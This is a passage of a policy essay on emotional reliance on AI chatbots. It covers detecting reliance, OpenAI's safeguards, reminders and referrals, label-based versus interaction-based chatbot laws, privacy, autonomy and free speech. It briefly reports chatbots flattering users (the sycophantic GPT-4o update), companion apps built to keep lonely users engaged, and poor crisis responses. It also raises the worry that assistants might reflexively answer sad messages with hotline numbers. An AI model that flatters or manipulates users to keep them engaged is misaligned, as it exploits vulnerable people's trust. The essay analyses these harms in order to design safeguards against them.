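Published accuracy figures can also be misleading, because a behaviour may be much rarer in real use than in the test. In the test of the 14 behaviours, one in five messages contained the behaviour in question. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on that test would wrongly flag 2.5% of the other messages. In the full set of chat histories, only 16 of 12,726 user messages treated the chatbot as uniquely able to meet the user's needs. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the detector's precision for that behaviour would fall to about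 4%. The real figure might be somewhat better, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples in the test. They also warn against treating their results as estimates of precision in real use.

### Responses that suit an uncertain flag

When a provider acts on one flag, about seven in eight of the people affected aren't reliant, so the response has to be harmless to them. The assistant could ask the woman with the secret whether anyone else knows how she is feeling. The question is reasonable whether or not she relies on the assistant, and her answer would provide some of the missing evidence.

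*From Reliance to Overreliance* recommends matching the response to the behaviour. If a user keeps letting the chatbot judge their feelings, it could ask for their own view first. If they treat it as their only source of support, it could encourage them to think of other sources. The paper also argues that more intrusive responses need stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone shouldn't justify a high-stakes response.

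Several signs of reliance, drawn from different kinds of evidence, might justify a direct but optional conversation with the user about how they use the assistant. Locking the account or contacting a relative would require much more, including human review and, except in an emergency, the user's agreement.

Even a change of tone can hurt someone who is attached to an assistant. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year. After an update made its replies more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using the companion. This is only one account, but it suggests that a provider that flags a user for reliance should avoid suddenly making the assistant cold.

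### ChatGPT's current safeguards

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models, and it included the category in its safety review of GPT-5.1. It also trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people. In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

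OpenAI estimated that, in real use, the new model gave about 80% fewer undesired replies in conversations about emotional reliance than the August version of GPT-5. On deliberately difficult conversations, OpenAI's automated grader found about 95% fewer than from the August version. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI reviewed 507 replies and found 42% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians compared the new model with a different one, so the figures don't directly conflict, but the large gap is a reason not to depend on the automated grader alone.

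ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions and moves some sensitive conversations to models that OpenAI considers safer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations among those the company needed to strengthen. By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gave no matching figure for emotional reliance.

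OpenAI has stricter rules for users it knows or predicts are under 18. With these users, GPT-6 Astra should refuse romantic role-play and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need more support, the model should encourage them to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted person. Because the rules can depend on a prediction, they will also apply to adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers.

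The most intrusive safeguard is an alert to another person. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive one if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can nominate someone they trust. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message without details of the chat.

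This procedure suits an uncertain flag fairly well because the user agreed to it in advance and a person checks the classifier's judgment. It covers self-harm but not reliance, so it wouldn't alert anyone that a user had stopped seeing friends. OpenAI's announcement gives no results for the alerts or the break suggestions.

An outside test was less favourable than OpenAI's own. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), published less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its improvements, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but rated their use for teenagers' mental health support an "unacceptable" risk. The group campaigns for chatbot laws, and its test covered support for a wide range of mental health conditions, not reliance in particular.

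### Notices, memory limits and engagement targets

Shi and colleagues want safeguards that start before anyone becomes dependent. They propose telling new users that an assistant may come to give them emotional support, and that this may make them less inclined to turn to other people. The assistant would also show a short notice whenever a conversation moved from a task to emotional support. For example, a user who asked for help with an apology and then began describing her guilt would see the notice.

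A provider can target such a notice much more accurately than it can identify reliant users, because emotional support is more common than reliance. If 3% of conversations involve emotional support, about 74% of those flagged by a classifier with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be flagged correctly. A mistaken notice would also do little harm beyond annoying the user.

Deciding when to show the notice is harder. *Tool or Companion?* describes the boundary between the two roles as eroding, so there may be no clear moment to show it. If it appears just after the woman admits her guilt, she may take it as a sign that she has said too much. Shi and colleagues expect notices to raise awareness but not eliminate the risk.

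They would also limit how much an assistant remembers from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next, because memory builds familiarity and can speed up attachment. This could slow attachment in new users, but memory isn't essential to attachment. Ayrin remained attached to Leo even though he repeatedly lost details of their relationship, and each loss distressed her. People would also have to explain a painful situation again every time they returned to it.

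A provider that limits an assistant's memory could still notice a pattern over several weeks by keeping a brief record for safety, without letting the assistant bring up, for example, a user's recent breakup. This seems possible because OpenAI's safety summaries are separate from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies.

The third proposal is to separate emotional support from engagement targets, such as time spent, number of messages and return visits. A company that rewards its model for these has a reason to make lonely people stay. It could leave emotional conversations out of the data it uses to train models and choose between them. Classifier errors would matter less here, since wrongly excluding a conversation about a spreadsheet wouldn't affect the user.

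A rule against engagement targets would probably have to cover users' ratings as well. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, not time spent. A company could stop measuring how long people use its product and still train its model to tell them what they want to hear.

Shi and colleagues also call for independent audits of whether heavy use of AI for emotional support is associated with rising loneliness or less contact between people. These audits would measure what happens to users, whereas OpenAI's published results mostly describe its models' replies.

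### Whether reminders, breaks and referrals help

Several laws require chatbots to remind people that they aren't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media technology, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders may do little good and some harm. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

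They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. A reminder might therefore encourage people to reveal more, which tends to increase closeness. WUWM (2026) adds that such disclosures aren't protected as they would be with a doctor or lawyer.

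Reminding a lonely person that their only source of comfort isn't human could also make them feel worse. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They note that one young person expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

The argument that reminders won't prevent attachment is strong and is consistent with what users of ChatGPT and Replika have told researchers, but the argument that reminders cause harm is more speculative. People may confide in a chatbot because they know it is a machine, but it doesn't follow that reminding them will make them confide more. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be less risky in less emotional conversations, and want research on when to send or pause them.

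The evidence on breaks is indirect. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but they had agreed to stop and were paid to. Suggesting a break after a long session is a much weaker intervention, and users can ignore it. It might still help someone who has lost track of time, a more modest aim than reducing loneliness.

There is a clearer reason to refer users to other people, since talking to a person can correct the belief that people will judge them. But referrals can fail if the assistant doesn't consider what help the user can get. In one of the donated chat histories, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, partly because she wouldn't have to worry about burdening anyone. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The repeated hotline referrals in Microsoft's study failed in a similar way.

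Companies could test reminders, break suggestions and referrals fairly easily by showing each to a random half of eligible users. Some weeks later, they would need to ask volunteers in both groups how lonely they felt and whom they had talked to. Counting how many people closed the app wouldn't be enough, because someone might close it after a reminder either to call a friend or because the reminder upset them.

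## Should safeguards follow the interaction or the label?

Even a provider that can detect some signs of reliance may have no duty to look for them, because most chatbot laws classify a product before anyone has typed a word. The alternative is an interaction-based safeguard, meaning a protection triggered by the observed pattern of a person's use, whatever the product is called. The case for it has four premises:

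1. Reliance: some people come to rely emotionally on general-purpose assistants.
2. Interaction: the risk to a user depends more on what happens between them and the chatbot than on the product's label.
3. Observation: providers can observe the relevant pattern of use.
4. Benefit: acting on that pattern does more good than harm.

Shi and colleagues defend most of this. They want the law to cover systems based on what those systems do in practice, and to address changes over months as well as single conversations. But some of the premises are better supported than others.

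### Testing the premises

The premise requires only that some people become reliant, whereas most doubts about reliance concern how common it is. The trials found small average effects, and OpenAI estimates that only 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened attachment, but that is more than a million people. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, cites a six-month study in which conversations about tasks often drifted into more intimate ones, and some participants became dependent or isolated. It also cites a British survey on AI companions in which teenagers' preferred "companion" was ChatGPT, at 78%. That preference doesn't establish reliance, since a teenager can prefer ChatGPT but rarely use it.

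A 2025 test described by JCOTS is better evidence against the interaction premise. Researchers simulated teenagers in crisis, for example with suicidal thoughts or after a sexual assault. The general-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and the companion products only 22.2% of the time. The researchers played the user in every conversation, so the gap presumably came from the products, and someone who knew only the labels could have predicted which kind would do worse.

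The label didn't cause the failures. The companion products had fewer safeguards than the assistants, and fewer than half had an explicit policy on self-harm, while all the assistants did. A company could add safeguards and a self-harm policy without changing a product's label.

A law covering only companion products would also miss most failures if far more people use assistants. In Elon University's poll, 83% of the people it classed as companion users had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. Suppose 83 people have a crisis while using an assistant and 8 while using a companion product, and the assistant responds badly 20% of the time and the companion product 78%. The assistant would give about 17 bad responses and the companion product about 6, so nearly three quarters would fall outside the law. The true share may be lower, because people in crisis may be more likely to use companion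 products.

The interaction premise therefore holds only if "interaction" includes the chatbot's side of the conversation, which depends on how the company built the chatbot. JCOTS similarly concludes that separating companion products from other chatbots used for companionship is "not meaningful" for policy, though it accepts that companion products carry heightened risks. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, likewise count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended.

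Providers can observe emotional reliance only to a limited extent. Much of it happens offline, and most people flagged by a single check would not be reliant. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have required operators to identify users who were developing emotional dependence and reduce the risk, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation per day. Published methods can't identify these users reliably, and JCOTS, which studied the bill after legislators referred it, doesn't include such a duty among its policy options. But a provider can usually tell that a conversation has turned to emotional support, or that someone has been typing for three hours, and that is enough to justify a mild response.

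The premise that safeguards help users has the least support, because the evidence for reminders, breaks and referrals is mostly indirect. Some safeguards could also do harm. A New York bill, S 5668, would require certain companion chatbots to shut down for 24 hours after detecting possible self-harm. Someone with nobody else to talk to would then lose the chatbot when they were most at risk. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects to the bill on constitutional grounds.

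Whether a response helps also depends on the person's alternatives. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what would have happened otherwise, so it is not a fixed property of the chatbot. Without the chatbot, the housebound woman with no other company may spend the evening alone, while someone else may call a sister. The provider often can't tell which alternative a user has.

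Knox and colleagues compare an AI companion with both a world without it and a world in which its makers designed it more responsibly. The housebound woman may be better off with her assistant than alone, but worse off than with one that encouraged her to accept her neighbour's offer to visit. The second comparison is the best reply to doubts about benefit because it shows that a provider can act without taking the assistant away. A provider also needs much less evidence to suggest that she see the neighbour than to lock her account.

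### One model sold under two names

Suppose a company sells one model as two apps, a writing assistant called Quill and a friend called Juno. They have the same instructions, memory and voice, and differ only in their names and advertising. A recently widowed man talks to one of them about his wife every night, and the conversations would be word for word the same in either app.

A law for companion products would protect him if he had downloaded Juno but not if he had downloaded Quill. Nothing about his situation justifies the difference, so for any one person the interaction seems to matter more than the label.

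Across many users, however, the name matters. Advertising a product as a friend will probably attract more lonely people, and they may confide sooner because they expect a friend. Public Citizen, a consumer group, notes that Replika's website promotes "The AI companion who cares". If reliance is more common among Juno's users than Quill's, the same warning sign is more likely to indicate actual reliance in a Juno user.

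A regulator should therefore treat the label as evidence of risk. But if the label were the only test, the company could escape the law by selling the model only as Quill.

### A companion app used only for writing

Suppose a novelist subscribes to a companion app because he likes the way its character criticises his chapters. He uses it for an hour every Sunday and never mentions his feelings. A label-based law might require the app to keep reminding him that the character isn't human. He doesn't need these reminders, and a law based on his pattern of use wouldn't require them.

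This seems to favour interaction-based safeguards, but the app may try to make him come back more often. It might message him on Wednesday to say that the character misses him, or offer him rewards for visiting every day. He shows no sign of reliance yet, so a safeguard triggered by his behaviour would begin only after these tactics had worked.

A product built to hold attention should face stricter rules from the first conversation. Because its design is the reason for those rules, they should also cover an assistant built the same way. Knox and colleagues list optimising for engagement among the possible causes of harm, which they present as hypotheses for others to test. They cite XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

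In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts part of this argument. Ambrose, who writes for the technology policy think tank ITIF, wants the law to distinguish companions from general-purpose chatbots. But she also criticises features such as a companion that becomes "emotionally distant" when a user doesn't log in every day. She would give parents controls over such features, which wouldn't help the novelist.

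A regulator can't always tell from the outside what a company trained its model to maximise. To enforce a rule against optimising for engagement, it would need to see the company's internal targets and test results.

### Privacy

To detect reliance, a company has to analyse some of the most intimate things people type and probably keep a record for weeks. Civil-liberties groups and think tanks have raised privacy objections to related measures. EFF says the age checks in the GUARD Act would tie chatbot use to people's real identities. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the CHATBOT Act would make companies collect more sensitive data. Ambrose objects to the same bill's collection of children's chat logs, because some teenagers ask chatbots about topics such as sexuality or health that they don't feel safe discussing at home. These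 concerns apply at least as strongly to software that searches conversations for signs of loneliness.

One reply is that a company already has to process every message to answer it, and OpenAI already checks messages for signs of self-harm. Some privacy advocates accept this kind of monitoring within limits. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law proposed on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other advocacy groups, would ban most profiling of users' personalities and behaviour but allow companies to process chats for user safety. Companies couldn't sell the chats or use them to target advertising, and the government would need a wiretap warrant to obtain them.

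The exemption seems a reasonable compromise, but "user safety" is a loose term, and the bill would let companies keep chats for up to ten years. A list of lonely people would be very useful to a scammer. The exemption would be easier to accept if companies had to delete flags after a few weeks and let users see their own.

Companies may also worry about being sued for monitoring conversations. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* reports that wiretap lawsuits over chatbots rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. A law that requires companies to look for emotional reliance should therefore specify what they may read and keep.

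### Autonomy

Adults may choose to rely on a chatbot, even if others think it unwise. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that if lawsuits over psychological harm succeed, companies will have to remove anything that could trigger their most vulnerable users and treat every adult as if they were "on suicide watch".

This is a strong objection to locking accounts or forcing people to take breaks. If a company had cut DiNello off because of a classifier's flag, it would have overruled a choice that may have been good for her.

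The objection is weaker when a safeguard helps people do what they want. Knox and colleagues distinguish first-order agency, which is getting what one wants now, from second-order agency, which also considers which desires one wants to act on. Their example is handing a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to quit. Some of the teenagers who posted on Reddit about failing to give up a chatbot were in a similar position. An assistant could let users set a time limit in the afternoon and remind them of it at two in the morning.

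JCOTS suggests giving everyone a default version with limited sycophancy, no simulated empathy, and no romantic or sexual conversation. People could create an account to use other versions. This would preserve choice, but those most at risk might be the first to switch. A default without simulated empathy might also seem cold to someone who is briefly upset and doesn't want an AI companion.

Ambrose argues that removing sycophancy would take away much of what attracts people to chatbots, and cites the finding by Cheng and colleagues that users prefer sycophantic models. But the same study found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship, so the replies people enjoy may not serve their interests. Ambrose also writes that only 9% of Claude's answers are sycophantic, but that figure covers only conversations seeking personal guidance, and the rate was much higher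 for guidance about relationships.

### Free speech

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the US Constitution protects what chatbots write. It criticises a judge who said Character.AI and the other defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". FIRE adds that American courts generally don't make speakers pay for psychological harm to a willing audience, even if the harm was foreseeable. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, developers also argue that restricting chatbots would unconstitutionally restrict speech.

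In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) replies that chatbots work more like interactive services that respond to individual users than like public squares. He argues that they therefore deserve far weaker protection. Garcia's suit against Character.AI might have tested this argument, but *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the case settled before any appeals court reviewed the question.

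Recent cases about social media and other online services give some indication of how courts might rule on chatbot laws:

- In February 2026, a federal court in Virginia temporarily blocked a law limiting minors' daily time on social media, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026).
- In March, a federal appeals court allowed California's requirement that platforms estimate children's ages to survive an early challenge, as Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports.
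- In August, a judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, and ruled that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' interests instead of free speech, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*.
- In November, the trade association NetChoice sued New York over a law that would make websites display warnings written by the state, as Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced.

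Rules about how a company designs its product may therefore be easier to defend than limits on how long people can use it. A required notice that a conversation has become emotional could face the same objection as New York's warnings. Because the notice would appear only when a user discussed certain subjects, a court might also decide that the law regulates speech by its content. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that recurring disclosures, and reports on particular categories of user speech, may raise First Amendment questions.

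A ban on training models to increase engagement would apply regardless of what a conversation is about. A company could still argue that its choice of training goals is a form of expression, but JCOTS has good reason to recommend rules about design features rather than content.

### Legal certainty for small companies

A law based on a product's label lets a small developer know its duties before release. If duties depended on the interaction instead, two programmers with a tutoring app couldn't know them in advance, because they can't predict whether a lonely pupil will start confiding in it.

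Ambrose warns that vague duties to prevent harm will lead to costly lawsuits and make companies restrict useful conversations about topics like mental health. She also argues that broad definitions impose duties on retail and customer service chatbots, which are very unlikely to make anyone emotionally dependent. The original CHAT Act, a federal bill about children and AI companions, could have covered Apple's Siri. Ambrose prefers a revised version from July 2026 that divides chatbots into tiers. Gluck and Fryc write that similar systems may also face different requirements from state to state.

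Ambrose is right about customer service, but her view that general-purpose chatbots don't simulate relationships is hard to reconcile with the experiences of DiNello and Ayrin. Lawmakers can also make broader rules more predictable. SB 796 would have covered only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users. JCOTS suggests exempting chatbots with certain limits, such as no memory between conversations or a three-hour cap on continuous use. The tutoring app could then qualify for the exemption by turning off its memory.

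Both approaches have gaps. A three-hour limit would do little for someone like Ayrin, who could spend 20 hours a week with Leo in shorter sessions. A size threshold would exempt a companion app with 400,000 users, even if it were riskier per user than ChatGPT. Small developers should get simpler rules, but not an exemption for products built to hold attention.

### The incentive not to look

If a company's duties begin only when it observes signs of reliance, it has a reason not to look for them. Law360 reports that OpenAI's defence in the Florida shooting lawsuit rests partly on not knowing, while the Raines, in their own suit, cite the company's self-harm flags as evidence against it. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to collect less such evidence.

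Advocates of stronger rules are especially concerned that companies disclose so little. Georgetown Law (2025) calls for real-time safety data and long-term measures that would let the public see whether harms are declining. Winters and colleagues would require monthly risk assessments and make companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause, even if the companies had taken all reasonable care. A company couldn't then escape liability by showing that it hadn't known about a problem, and looking for problems might help it prevent injuries.

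But such broad liability could make assistants less useful. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* reports that one tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and warns that companies facing broad liability will restrict what their models can say. An assistant might answer every sad message with a hotline number. A narrower alternative is to require large companies to survey a sample of volunteers about reliance and publish the results. The companies would have to look for the problem, but they wouldn't automatically be liable for every case they found.

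### Comparing four designs

Lawmakers could base protections on a product's label, its capabilities or the observed pattern of use. They could also give every user baseline protections and add duties triggered by a person's age or pattern of use.

| Design | Coverage | Cost | Privacy | Ease of evasion | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Users of products sold for companionship | Low | Good | Easy: the company changes its advertising | Benefit, and a close link between label and risk |
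| Capability | Most users of assistants, including many who don't need protection | Moderate | Good, unless it requires age checks | Harder: the company must remove features or qualify for an exemption | Reliance, interaction and benefit |
| Observed pattern | Anyone the provider flags, on any product | High | Poor | Easy if companies can avoid looking | All four |
| Baseline with added duties | Everyone, with more protection for minors and flagged users | Moderate to high | Good for the baseline, worse for the added duties | Hard for the baseline, easier for the added duties | Reliance, interaction and benefit for the baseline; all four for duties triggered by patterns |

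A label-based or capability-based law has to do more good than harm across everyone it covers, including a novelist or programmer who gets pointless reminders. A pattern-based law could spare most of these people, but if it cannot detect reliance reliably, it will miss many reliant users and interrupt many others.

The baseline design is the most promising because its main protections don't depend on detecting reliance. They could include a procedure for crises, an easy way to end conversations, a ban on training models to increase engagement, and advance notice before a company withdraws a model. Products built to hold attention would face stricter design rules, whatever their label. Duties triggered by a pattern of use could start with a mild step, such as an optional question about how the person uses the assistant, and become stronger only if trials showed that they helped.

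Age-triggered duties don't require a company to detect reliance, but they require a way to identify minors and evidence that minors need extra protection. EFF warns that when a law protects only minors, companies respond with age gates, and argues for offering the same privacy protection to everyone. That is a reason to put as much as possible in the baseline. For the remaining duties, Ambrose suggests a signal that parents can set on a child's device, so that chatbots don't have to collect more personal information. California's SB 1119 relies mainly on a similar signal.

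This design is more complicated than a single definition, and companies would dispute where each added duty begins. It would also miss some heavy users. Someone who spends two hours a night with ChatGPT and another two with Claude might look like a moderate user to both companies, which could see the full pattern only by sharing data about that person's conversations.
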